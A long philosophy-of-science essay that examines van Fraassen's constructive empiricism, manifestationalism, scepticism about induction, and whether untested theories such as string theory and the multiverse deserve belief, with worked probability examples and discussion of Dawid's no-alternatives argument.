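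Elgin's own view supports agnostics less than one might expect. In *Replies*, she discusses Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution competently but neither believes nor accepts it. Elgin says Stella understands the theory, as a historian might understand phlogiston theory, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about. Van Fraassen's agnostic is better placed than Stella because, unlike her, the agnostic accepts the theory and works with it. But Elgin also says that someone who grasps a true explanation of heat without any reason to think it true does not understand the phenomena. An agnostic who has studied Perrin's measurements may have such a reason and still decline to believe, but one who thinks no evidence could favour molecules over "as if" molecules seems to have no such reason.

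### When nobody agrees which parts are false

Cognitive science offers a closer match to the agnostic's position. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, points out that philosophers can argue about the ideal gas because they all agree which part of the derivation is false. There is no such agreement about explanations of the mind. Many psychologists explain perception and learning by supposing that people combine what they expected with what they observe according to Bayes' rule. Most researchers would call that an idealization, since it ignores how the brain actually does it. But these explanations also involve mental representations of probabilities, which some philosophers think are really in the head and others think are part of a simplified model. Similarly, neuroscientists often say that the cells that pass signals from the eye to the brain represent the visual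 world, though they rarely say this of single light-sensitive cells, and there is no agreement on how literally to take such statements.

Taylor argues that without such agreement, nobody can tell whether the understanding comes from an explanation's true parts or its false ones. He therefore recommends afactivism, but only for cognitive science and only for now. On this view, an explanation of cognition gives understanding if and only if people accept it, whether or not it is true. Following van Fraassen, he treats acceptance as a commitment to a research programme. Acceptance must also be rational, and whether it is rational depends on what the explanation is for, such as making predictions.

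A psychologist who uses mental representations every day without having decided whether they exist is much more like van Fraassen's agnostic than a physicist who uses the ideal gas is. Her case suggests that science can be productive while people suspend judgement about its central posits, as it was among the chemists. It does not show that truth is irrelevant to what she understands. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has an infection, they do not yet know whether an infection explains his cough, but it would be odd to conclude that it makes no difference whether he has one.

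Taylor's view is also looser than van Fraassen's, because it requires the commitment but not the belief that the theory is empirically adequate. Suppose psychologists accepted a theory of vision because it suggested good experiments, although they knew it was wrong about some visual illusions. Taylor could say that the theory helped them understand those illusions, as long as accepting it was rational for their purposes. Van Fraassen could not say that they fully accepted the theory, because they knew it was not empirically adequate.

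## Galaxies that nobody will ever see: belief beyond the evidence

Cosmologists expect the universe to keep expanding at an ever faster rate. If it does, and if it extends far enough, some galaxies are so distant that their light will never reach the Earth. These galaxies are still observable by van Fraassen's definition, because somebody close enough to one would see it with the naked eye, as people on Earth can see the Andromeda galaxy on a dark night. Anyone who fully accepts a theory of galaxies therefore believes its claims about these galaxies too, although nobody on Earth will ever be able to check them.

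Distance in time has the same effect. Van Fraassen discusses a colony of bacteria that lived in Antarctica several million years before humans existed. According to Hricko, he holds that a theory fits the colony if one of its models gives the actual numbers of bacteria, whether or not anyone counted them. The example is odd because, on van Fraassen's view, people cannot observe individual bacteria.

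An electron is the opposite case. Nobody can see one, but physicists have tested claims about its charge since before Millikan watched his oil drops. Observable things and testable things are therefore different groups:

| | People can test claims about it | Nobody will ever test claims about it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The moons of Jupiter | A galaxy whose light will never reach us |
| Unobservable | The electron's charge | The solar system's velocity through absolute space |

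The distinction that matters in constructive empiricism is between the rows of this table, not the columns. Accepting a theory requires believing its claims about the distant galaxy, while believing its claims about the electron is optional. The view is therefore not that we should believe only what we can test.

Van Fraassen might object to the electron's place in the table on the grounds that experiments test what a theory implies about dials and oil drops, and never separately test whether electrons exist. He argued in 1985 that believing a theory true carries no more risk of refutation than believing it empirically adequate, because only observations could prove either belief wrong. He called the realist's extra courage "empty strutting and posturing". But a belief about a galaxy whose signals can never reach us carries no risk of refutation either.

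### Why not stop at what people have seen?

There are at least four things one might believe about a successful theory, each stronger than the one before:

| The theory is | It is right about | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate so far | Everything people have observed | Last year's eclipses |
| Manifestly adequate | Everything people ever observe | Next year's eclipses |
| Empirically adequate | Everything observable | The distant galaxy |
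| True | Everything | Electrons |

The evidence collected so far fits all four claims equally well. In *What is constructive empiricism?* (1994), Gideon Rosen asked why an empiricist may believe that a theory is "adequate to everything observable" if today's evidence favours that claim no more than "adequate so far". Asay and Bordner make the same point with van Fraassen's own words in *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism* (2015). In his passage about empty strutting, they replace "true" with "empirically adequate" and "empirically adequate" with "manifestly adequate", and get an equally good argument against constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen replied to Rosen in 1994, but he dealt only with the paper's opening sections and put off the later objections, which he called "serious and important".

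One response is manifestationalism, which holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what people actually observe, past, present and future. The philosopher Peter Railton named the view in 1989. His example is a theory that implies both that all swans are white and that every swan anyone observes is white. A manifestationalist who accepts the theory is committed only to the second claim. Asay and Bordner know of nobody who has ever held this view. Philosophers mostly use it to object to constructive empiricism, claiming that the arguments for constructive empiricism lead to manifestationalism and that manifestationalism is absurd.

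The view does not fully answer Rosen's question either. Gava (2019), in *A Modest Refutation of Manifestationalism*, points out that a manifestationalist who accepts a theory still believes it will be right about observations that people make in the next millennium, which is also a leap of faith. To avoid any such leap, she would have to believe only that the theory has been adequate so far, and she could then accept it without expecting anything of it. Gava doubts that anyone would call something accepted on those terms a scientific theory.

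### The last Etruscan urns

Rosen makes his main objection to manifestationalism with a story about an archaeologist whose theory of Etruscan urns fits every urn found so far. Only she may dig in the one patch of ground still unexplored, and she could also destroy it before anyone sees what it contains. A real scientist would dig, but if success means being right about the urns that people observe, digging can only put her success at risk, while destroying the site would guarantee it. A constructive empiricist has no such reason to destroy the site, because her theory has to be right about the buried urns whether or not anyone sees them.

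Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, rely on this objection. They say that good scientists push beyond what people have observed, and that manifestationalism gives no scientific reason to do so. They picture a range of possible aims for science, from truth about everything to truth about only what people are observing right now. Scientists' bold theorizing pulls us towards the first and the empiricist's modesty towards the second, and constructive empiricism balances the two.

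Asay and Bordner give five replies to Rosen:

- The archaeologist's theory is not yet manifestly adequate, because that depends on future observations too.
- She could not know that it was adequate even if it were.
- Destroying the site does not prevent new observations. It only replaces observations of urns with others, such as how archaeologists feel after blowing up their own sites.
- The aim is to end up with an adequate theory, not to protect the present one. If she digs and finds an urn that doesn't fit, she can adopt a better theory.
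- An account of what counts as success does not tell anybody which observations to make. She digs if she wants to know what is there.

Gava answers that the third reply ignores what her theory is about. A theory of Etruscan urns does not have to explain the moods of archaeologists, so destroying the site would protect the theory. This seems correct, and it also weakens the first two replies, since once the last site is gone there may be no more urns for the theory to account for. The fourth reply is better because it shows that manifestationalism does not forbid digging, but it gives her no reason to prefer the better theory to the one she could have kept without digging. The fifth offers her curiosity as the reason, but she is curious about what lies in the ground, whether or not anyone ever sees it. Rosen could say that science aims to get exactly this right.

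Constructive empiricism faces a similar objection. Suppose physicists could create laboratory conditions that would otherwise never exist. If they don't run the experiment, there will be no phenomenon for their theory to get wrong, so why should they run it? Dellsén's objection about newcomers with sharper senses has the same form. Monton and van Fraassen give three answers. First, a correct prediction about a new phenomenon makes the theory empirically stronger, and an empiricist may want that. Second, scientists compete, and producing a surprising new phenomenon is a good way to discredit a rival theory. Third, laboratory results rule out hypotheses about what happens in nature.

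These are good answers, but a manifestationalist can use all of them. The archaeologist may also want a stronger theory, or to defeat a colleague's, and a newly found urn may change what she thinks about those already in museums. So such stories do little to show that science aims at empirical adequacy rather than manifest adequacy.

Hricko draws a different lesson from the urns. In 2025 he proposed that science has several aims, none of them primary. They include constructing manifestly adequate theories, making new observations, and producing new phenomena. On this view, the archaeologist should dig because new observations are worth having for their own sake. The proposal fits what scientists do, although a critic could say that Hricko has simply added the aim that Rosen found missing.

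Hricko prefers manifest adequacy because he considers it what the philosopher Hasok Chang calls an operational ideal, a goal that nobody will reach but that people can get closer to by trying, such as a virus test that never misses an infection. Scientists can approach manifest adequacy by making theories fit more and more observations. But he argues that they can do nothing to approach a fit with things that nobody will ever observe. Most scientists would disagree and say that a law of bacterial growth that keeps passing laboratory tests is probably getting closer to the truth about the ancient colony too. Hricko can reject this only because he doubts that inductive reasoning, which extends what we have observed to what we haven't, can support such a claim. He says he shares this doubt with van Fraassen.

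### Is constructive empiricism a form of scepticism?

Norton, in a chapter he last revised in September 2025, thinks this doubt is the key to van Fraassen's whole position. Scientific realists normally say we should believe theories that are strongly supported by evidence. Norton finds no comparable condition in van Fraassen's account of acceptance, and no guide to which theories deserve acceptance. He concludes that van Fraassen's view rests on an absolute scepticism about induction, which van Fraassen did not notice at first.

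The evidence is mostly van Fraassen's own statements over nearly three decades. In *The Scientific Image* he says that evidence does not warrant concluding that a theory is true if the theory has implications about the unobservable. He sees at once that the same reasoning might show that evidence never warrants any conclusion that goes beyond it. He calls that result "quite unacceptable", because people draw such conclusions every day and are not irrational to do so. Norton says he could not understand the two pages in which van Fraassen tries to avoid this result.

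In 1985 van Fraassen wrote that "inductive logic is a make-believe theory" whose principles nobody has ever written down. He also imagined a man in a glass booth who learns about the world only from a ticker tape. The man treats each printed statement as certain and adjusts his opinions to fit. Van Fraassen argued that if the tape never mentions anything theoretical, the man's opinions about theories come mainly from those he brought into the booth. In 2007 he wrote that there is "no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond our evidence", meaning that nothing about the evidence itself entitles us to do so.

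With this last statement, van Fraassen grants most of Rosen's point. He goes on to say that if there is a rationale for drawing the line at the observable, it cannot rest purely on what the evidence supports. His rationale has to come from his view of what science is. That is consistent with his definitions, which specify what a person believes *if* she accepts a theory and leave open whether she should accept it. But the statement creates a problem for Dellsén's restated version of empiricism, on which scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its empirical adequacy. If evidence never supports anything beyond itself, then under that norm scientists should not accept any theory.

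Norton's word "scepticism" could mislead, though. Van Fraassen says that people have every right to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, which a traditional sceptic denies, but that no rule of reason obliges them to.

### Belief as a choice

Van Fraassen calls this view of rationality voluntarism. In 1984 he described judgement as a matter of commitment and intention, and wrote that "belief is a matter of the will". On this view, a person may rationally believe more than her evidence establishes, but she doesn't have to. She may believe in the distant galaxy alone, in both the galaxy and electrons, or in neither.

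Van Fraassen later applied the same idea to empiricism itself. In the 1980s he described it as the thesis that experience is our only source of information about the world. By 2007 he was calling this "My Mistake". One trouble is that the thesis seems to undermine itself, because it is hard to see what experience could show that experience is our only source. He proposed instead that empiricism is a *stance*, a cluster of attitudes and commitments that may include some beliefs but does not consist of them. On this view, an empiricist rejects certain demands for explanation, is dissatisfied with explanations that postulate new things, and admires science as a way of inquiring, whatever its current theories say. According to *Grounded empiricism* (Votsis, 2025), van Fraassen has not tried since the early 2000s to show that constructive empiricism is better than realism. He defends it as one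 rationally coherent stance and accepts that a realist stance can be coherent too.

How much guidance does this leave? People still have to keep their beliefs consistent and their probabilities coherent, which is what Ann failed to do when she gave a bonus to good explanations. But coherence alone allows very different expectations. Suppose a thousand samples of tin have all melted at 232°C, and two chemists, Ada and Ben, wonder about the next one. Before the first sample Ada thought that any share of tin samples might melt at that temperature, from none to all, and considered every share equally likely. The rules of probability then imply that after *n* samples have melted at 232°C and none has failed to, her probability for the next is:

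(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) = 1001/1002 = 99.9%

From the start, Ben treated each sample as a separate toss of a fair coin, so his probability for the next sample is 50% and will still be 50% after a million more. He is as coherent as Ada. Most people would say that he has failed to learn from experience, but a voluntarist who asks only for coherence cannot call him irrational. He is like the man in the glass booth, whose starting opinions determine what he can learn from the tape.

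Van Fraassen can reply that nobody starts from nothing. Ada has grown up with opinions about metals, and she can use coherence to work out what they commit her to. This is useful advice for Ada, but it does not help her persuade Ben. Norton makes a similar complaint about stances. People are free to think of the world as benevolent or malevolent, beautiful or ugly, and they may find comfort in it. Such an attitude helps them discover things only if it happens to match how the world is, and then it helps because it matches, not because they chose it freely.

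The complaint is fair, but defenders of induction have a problem too. Since Hume, nobody has produced a proof of induction's reliability that most philosophers accept. Ada cannot show that her way of forming expectations will keep working without assuming what Ben doubts. Van Fraassen gives up the claim that Ben is making a mistake. This is a large concession, because he can then defend a scientist who believes in the distant galaxy only by an argument that would equally defend one who expects nothing beyond what people have already seen.

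### Detectors in place of eyes

Votsis thinks empiricists should first ask why anyone trusts the senses. He gives two reasons. A working sense organ gives similar outputs for similar things and different outputs for different things, at least in good conditions and within some range. When people rely on those outputs, they also predict the world and deal with it successfully. Both are also true of many instruments. In one study he cites, electron microscope images were essential or influential in diagnosing about three quarters of a set of kidney biopsies. He therefore counts anything such an instrument can detect as observable, including atoms. He leaves dark matter undecided, because physicists have inferred it largely from theory.

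This moves the line much closer to the boundary between testable and untestable, and it suits scientists' habits better than a line at the naked eye. The distant galaxy is still a problem, because no detector on Earth will ever register it, so it is not observable to us. But Votsis also counts a thing as observable in a wider sense if *some* community, perhaps of aliens or artificial agents, has a detector that can register it. He says science should produce theories that are right about all and only the things observable in this wider sense. So whether our theories should cover the galaxy seems to depend on whether anyone near it has such a detector, which we cannot find out.

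Votsis's tests also rely on a detector's past performance. Ben could grant that an electron microscope has been right about every biopsy so far and still give it an even chance of being right about the next. Votsis has a good argument that instruments deserve as much trust as eyes, but he does not try to answer the doubt about induction, which applies to both.

### The spaceship that leaves for good

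In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, advises readers to ask what experiences each belief leads them to expect, and to drop any belief that leads them to expect none. Someone who drops a bowling ball from a 120-metre building needs beliefs about gravity and the building's height to expect the crash about five seconds later. He gives phlogiston as an example of a belief that predicted nothing in advance. This is unfair to Priestley, as his experiment with minium shows.

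This sounds stricter than constructive empiricism, but Yudkowsky denies that expectations of experience are the only legitimate beliefs. He writes that the atoms in a brick are there even though we don't see them. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* extends this to things that will never again affect anyone on Earth. Suppose people send a spaceship towards a distant cluster of galaxies at nearly the speed of light. By the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. In a later post, *The Fabric of Real Things*, he says the claim that the ship does not vanish when it passes out of reach is true but untestable.

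He argues from well-tested laws of physics, which imply that matter and energy do not disappear. Anyone who believes these laws should therefore believe that the ship still exists. He calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. Believing that the ship vanishes would require an extra law that no observation supports, and that would be belief in the *additional* invisible.

But a law with the exception built in, "matter is conserved until it passes out of our reach", would fit every observation just as well. Yudkowsky prefers the version without the exception because it is simpler, and he measures simplicity by the length of the shortest message that states the theory. There are 2¹⁰⁰ messages of 100 bits, so a theory that takes 100 bits to state starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the exception takes another 20 bits, the version that includes it starts out 2²⁰, or about a million,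 times less probable. No observation will change that ratio, just as none could decide between molecules and "as if" molecules. Extra galaxies don't make a theory less probable, because the same equations cover them and the message gets no longer.

This rule, applied to the table of observable and testable things, supports belief in Jupiter's moons, electrons and the ship, but not in Newton's claim that the centre of the solar system is at rest, because the laws of motion do not imply that claim. The galaxy that nobody has ever seen is a slightly harder case than the ship, because conservation laws alone do not imply that it exists. We also have to assume that the universe continues in much the same way beyond the part we can see, though a universe that stopped just there would need a special rule.

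Van Fraassen agrees with Yudkowsky about the ship. It is observable, so anyone who fully accepts the physics believes that it carries on. They disagree about a photon sent in the same direction. Van Fraassen holds that light is unobservable, so he considers belief in the photon optional at any distance. He would also reject the argument from simplicity, because he counts simplicity, like explanatory power, as only a practical merit. Yudkowsky's rule gives Ada a reason to think that Ben is mistaken, because "tin melts at 232°C" is a much shorter message than a list of a thousand separate accidents. But the rule does this by fixing the starting probabilities, and van Fraassen denies that people must all start from the same ones to be rational.

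Yudkowsky adds that the question could one day be practical. People might have to decide whether to pay for such a ship so that its passengers could found a colony and live happily. Nobody on Earth would ever learn whether they succeeded, and the money would be well spent only if the colonists went on existing after their last signal arrived.

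## String theory and the multiverse: explanatory merit without a test

Anyone who believes that the spaceship still exists after its last signal relies on laws that physicists have tested many times, but nobody has confirmed the claims that set string theory and the multiverse apart from established physics. The case for believing these theories is mostly that they would explain a lot that puzzles physicists and that nobody has found anything better, so it depends heavily on whether explanatory merit is a reason for belief.

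### What strings would explain

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and the other known forces with quantum theory. When they try to treat gravity the same way as the other forces, their calculations produce infinities that they cannot remove. Cabrera writes in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that string theory attracts physicists because it may both solve this problem and unify all four forces.

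String theory replaces point-like particles with vibrating strings. Caltech estimates in *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"* that these strings are about a billion billion times smaller than a proton. One pattern of vibration would be an electron, another a quark, and another the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. The mathematics requires ten dimensions of space and time. Since people notice only four, the other six must be curled up too tightly to detect.

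To see strings of that size directly, physicists would need an accelerator roughly a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, the largest in the world. The theory is also unfinished. Physicists hoped it would yield the masses and charges of particles, which they now have to measure. Instead they found something like 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each with its own way of curling up the extra dimensions. Nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that string theory remains the most popular candidate for a unified theory, while its long-standing critic Peter Woit calls it "not even wrong".

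### Why is the cosmological constant so small?

The multiverse addresses a different puzzle. Empty space seems to have a small energy, called the cosmological constant, which makes the universe expand faster and faster. Simple estimates of this energy from quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the value astronomers find.

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg considered what follows if there are many regions like our universe, each with its own value of the cosmological constant. In most of them the constant would be large, and space would expand too fast for matter to gather into galaxies. No observers would exist in those regions, so any astronomer would find a small value.

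Weinberg also estimated how dense the energy of empty space could be without preventing galaxies from forming. This energy keeps the same density as the universe expands, while matter thins out. Astronomers had already seen quasars, which lie in galaxies, from a time when distances in the universe were 5.5 times smaller than today. Matter was then 5.5³, or about 166, times denser than it is now. If the energy of empty space had been much denser than matter was then, those galaxies could hardly have formed. In his full calculation, Weinberg put the upper limit at about 550 times today's density of matter.

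Most physicists at the time expected the constant to be exactly zero, for some undiscovered reason. Weinberg's argument gave no reason to expect it to be far below the largest value that would let galaxies form. In 1998 two teams studying distant supernovae found that the constant is not zero, and later measurements put it at about twice today's density of matter. That is well below that limit, but Weinberg and two colleagues calculated that a typical observer would have a 5% to 12% chance of finding a value so low.

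This is the closest the multiverse has come to a successful prediction, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the ceiling follows from the existence of galaxies whether there is one universe or many. Only the expectation that the value would not be far below the ceiling depends on the other regions, and it also assumes that they are like ours in other ways. If matter started out lumpier in some of them, galaxies could form there despite a much larger constant.

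In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that the energy behind the accelerating expansion of the universe has weakened over time, which would mean that the cosmological constant is not constant. The evidence fell short of what physicists usually require for a discovery. If the result holds up, the multiverse argument will need changing, though physicists will still want to know why the energy is so small.

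String theory could provide the range of values that Weinberg's argument needs. If only one solution in 10¹²⁰ has a cosmological constant as small as ours, there are still 10³⁸⁰ such solutions. But this combines two untested theories and also requires some process that turns the solutions into actual regions of space.

### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, thinks that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before anyone tests its distinctive claims. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he starts with general relativity, which has passed many tests. Some other theory might fit all the old data but predict a different result for the next experiment. Physicists still expect general relativity's prediction to be right because they know of no such theory and suspect that none exists. So trust in even a well-tested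 theory depends on a judgement about alternatives that nobody has thought of.

Dawid offers three kinds of evidence for that judgement:

- No alternatives: physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- Track record: similar theories, which physicists reached by similar reasoning, later passed their tests.
- Unexpected links: the theory also explains things that it was not designed to explain.

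String theory began in 1968 as a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It failed at that, and its equations contained an unwanted particle. In 1974 physicists realised that this particle had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. If many theories could do what string theory was meant to do, physicists would have been lucky to hit on one that also happened to contain the graviton.

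The Higgs particle is his main example of a good track record. Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology* summarises his account. Without the Higgs, the standard model of particle physics could not explain why particles have mass, and physicists knew of no other satisfactory explanation. They were therefore confident that the Higgs existed long before they detected it in 2012.

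The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked this approach in *Nature* in 2014. Cabrera quotes their complaint that it meant "breaking with centuries of philosophical tradition of defining scientific knowledge as empirical". They wanted to call only testable theories science. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, replied that ordinary probability theory can handle such arguments, so science needs no new method. Dawid's evidence does come from observation, but of physicists at work. Ellis and Silk have a better case for saying that such evidence is usually weak than for saying that it can't count at all.

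### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can support a theory. Call the theory H. They make five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none tells us nothing more about whether H is empirically adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem does not depend on how many alternatives exist.
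3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both a failed search and H's adequacy more likely.

It follows that a failed search raises the probability that H is adequate.

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 30% chance that H has no alternatives and a 70% chance that it has many. She gives H an 80% chance of being adequate in the first case and 10% in the second. If there are no alternatives, the search is bound to fail. If there are many, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. She thinks easy and hard are equally likely, so with many alternatives the search fails half the time overall. Then:

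- Probability that H is adequate, before the search: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%
- Probability that the search fails: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%
- Probability that H is adequate, after a failed search: (0.3 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.65 = 42%

The proof is short when there are only two possibilities. If the search had no bearing on H, the chance that H is adequate *and* the search fails would be the product of the two separate chances. It exceeds that product by:

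0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0735

Assumption 5 makes both brackets positive, so the excess is positive whatever the exact figures are. The general proof adds up a term like this for every pair of possible numbers. A second theorem covers people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a version that doesn't need assumption 2.

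But a failed search also supports a less flattering conclusion:

| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| H has no alternatives | 30% | 46% |
| H is empirically adequate | 31% | 42% |
| The problem is hard | 50% | 72% |

In this example, the failure multiplies the probability that H is adequate by 1.36 and the probability that the problem is hard by 1.43. Dawid and colleagues point out this danger themselves. Physicists have failed for decades to solve quantum gravity, and that may be better evidence that the problem is hard than that string theory is adequate.

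The theorem also leaves open how much a failed search for alternatives supports a theory. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* objects that the support can be too small to matter. If a search would fail 98% of the time even when there were many alternatives, its failure would raise H's probability only from 31% to 31.3%. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that an empiricist will find the proof circular, because it can persuade only people who are already persuaded. This objection has some force, since anyone who grants assumption 5 has already agreed that the number of alternatives affects both the search and the theory's prospects. But people often grant premises without noticing what follows from them, so the proof could still persuade some of them.

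The theorem's conclusion is about empirical adequacy, not truth, which matters for realists. Dawid and colleagues count theories that make the same predictions as one theory, so the Copenhagen and pilot-wave versions of quantum mechanics count as one. Otherwise anyone could invent endless alternatives that no observation could tell apart. They also define empirical adequacy as agreement with past and future observations, which is closer to manifest adequacy than to van Fraassen's notion. So the theorem could raise a physicist's confidence in string theory's predictions without favouring the claim that strings exist over the claim that the world only appears as if they do. Van Fraassen can accept the theorem, because it describes only what coherence requires of people who hold certain opinions.

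### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to distrust failed searches for alternative theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day and that later scientists accepted. The bad-lot argument raises only the possibility of such failures. General relativity, for example, fits the observations that had made Newton's theory of gravity convincing, but nobody thought of it for more than two centuries after Newton published his theory.

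In a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Nowry (2024) similarly argues that Dawid's arguments would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the ether, which physicists later abandoned, about as well as they support string theory.

Dawid relies on the track record to answer such worries. If earlier theories of the same kind passed their tests, perhaps there are usually few alternatives in this part of physics. Suppose the physicist is persuaded, and starts with a 70% chance that H has no alternatives. Her probability that H is adequate then begins at 59% and rises to 68% after a failed search for alternatives. Most of her confidence comes from the track record, so it depends heavily on which theories she counts. The Higgs was a success, but many physicists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the extra particles that go with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between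 the particles of matter and those that carry forces. It has not found them, and Nowry thinks this undermines the argument from past success.

A proof that string theory has no alternatives would support it more than a failed search for them, and recent work is a small step towards such a proof. Physicists write down general requirements for how particles scatter off one another and ask which formulas satisfy them. Physics World's *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics* describes one such calculation, in which the only solution was the Veneziano amplitude, the 1968 formula that string theory grew out of. One of the requirements concerns how scattering behaves at very high energies, and Wolchover reports that Woit called its use "sophistry". Clifford Cheung, one of the physicists involved, says the result cannot verify string theory.

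In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two collaborators reached the same formula without assuming anything about strings, but they assumed the highest level of supersymmetry, which is not seen in nature. Their result also covers only an approximation to the full formula. Pedro Vieira, who has worked on similar problems, told Wolchover that something like it is probably true of the real world but may be impossible to prove. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, doubts that ordinary scattering makes sense at such tiny distances, where space and time may be far from flat.

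These results are better evidence than a failed search because they show exactly what a rival would have to reject. But Newton's followers could also have proved a good deal from assumptions about space and time that turned out to be wrong.

Dawid's arguments give less support to the multiverse. 4gravitons' *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* (2016), a post on a physics blog, concludes that the multiverse does not yet merit this kind of support. Physicists have no agreed theory of how the regions arise or how to count the observers in them, so it is unclear what the theory is and hard to say that it has no alternatives.

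### More content, less probability

A realist who treats explanatory merit as a sign of truth will count what string theory would explain as some evidence for it, even without a test. For van Fraassen it is a reason to work with the theory and no reason to believe it. His argument is that to explain more, a theory usually has to include more claims, and each extra claim is another way to be wrong. The rule for any claims *A* and *B* is:

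P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*)

The last factor cannot be more than 1, so adding *B* can never raise the probability. Suppose a physicist's opinions are:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everything observable is as string theory implies | 10% |
| The same, and there really are strings | 10% × 1/2 = 5% |
| The same, and there are many universes with different constants | 5% × 2/5 = 2% |

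The last claim explains the most and is the least probable. Other figures would give the same order, except that two rows could tie.

Realists can accept this and reply that nobody has to choose between a theory and a part of it. Scientists choose between rivals, and a rich theory can do better than a modest rival if it makes the evidence more likely. Take a physicist in 1987 who thinks many universes a million times less probable than a single universe whose constant could have had any value up to the quantum estimate. On the single-universe theory, the chance of a constant as small as ours is about 1 in 10¹²⁰. With many universes, a typical observer's chance is about 1 in 10. When the measurements come in, she should favour many universes by a factor of:

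10⁻⁶ × 10¹¹⁹ = 10¹¹³

The reply is correct, and the huge number shows how much explanatory merit could count for. But relying on that number is risky because she has compared only two theories. An unknown law might make the constant small in a single universe, which would also fit the measurements. She has good reason to reject the theory that there is only one universe and its constant is random. How strongly she should believe in other universes depends on how likely she thinks such a law is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

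The reply also does not refute van Fraassen's point, because a theory can be better than all its rivals and still be less probable than the claim that it is right about everything observable. Some beautiful explanations have also failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Milena Ivanova's example of the Kaluza–Klein theory, which unified gravity with electromagnetism by adding a fifth dimension. Most physicists regard that theory as a failure, while the less elegant standard model has passed its tests.

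### One disease or two

When an extra claim explains something, people often forget that adding it cannot make the whole more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations than to a break in relations for any reason, which includes a break after an invasion.

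Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people also overrate simple explanations. She asked 144 students to imagine being a doctor on a planet with 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two others each cause only one. The students read how many aliens have each disease and chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

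The single disease always affected 50 aliens, and Lombrozo varied the other two numbers. When the other diseases affected 250 and 220 aliens, for example, an alien's chance of having both was 250/750 × 220/750, or about 10%, if the diseases are independent. That makes the two-disease explanation about 1.5 times as probable as the single disease, which affects 6.7% of aliens. Each student saw only one set of numbers, with 18 students for each set:

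| Two diseases, compared with one | Chose the single disease |
|---|---|
| 1/15 as probable | 94% |
| 1.5 times as probable | 61% |
| Twice as probable | 67% |
| 10 times as probable | 39% |

Lombrozo estimated from all the answers that the students favoured the simpler explanation, one disease rather than two, by a factor of about four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this preference sound stronger by reporting that most students chose two diseases only when they were ten times as probable as one. Lombrozo tested ratios of three and ten but nothing in between.

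In a further experiment, some students also read that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work this out for themselves. So many of the students seem to have preferred the single disease because they used simplicity as a substitute for a calculation. The preference could also distort what people remembered. In another version, students saw pictures of the aliens instead of reading numbers. When two diseases were twice as probable as one, those who still chose the single disease estimated on average that it affected 19% of aliens. The others estimated 8%, which was close to the truth.

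The Encyclopedia takes this sort of evidence to show that a taste for simplicity comes from practical needs or human psychology, not from an ability to detect the truth. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A preference for simplicity misled some students who had the disease frequencies, but it can be a sensible guide for someone without them, since one rare disease is usually more probable than two. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, and found that it reversed with a different pattern of causes. Physicists who admire string theory have no frequencies to check their preference against, so the experiment is a reason for them to be careful, but not evidence that they are wrong.

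### Working on a theory without accepting it

Van Fraassen's agnostic about electrons has a great deal of evidence that atomic theory is right about everything observable, but a string theorist has no comparable evidence. Nobody has found a solution of string theory that reproduces all the known particles and their masses, so it is not clear that the theory fits even what people have already observed. Constructive empiricists and realists ought to agree, then, that full acceptance of string theory is not yet justified. Their dispute over whether acceptance requires belief in strings comes up only if the theory succeeds.

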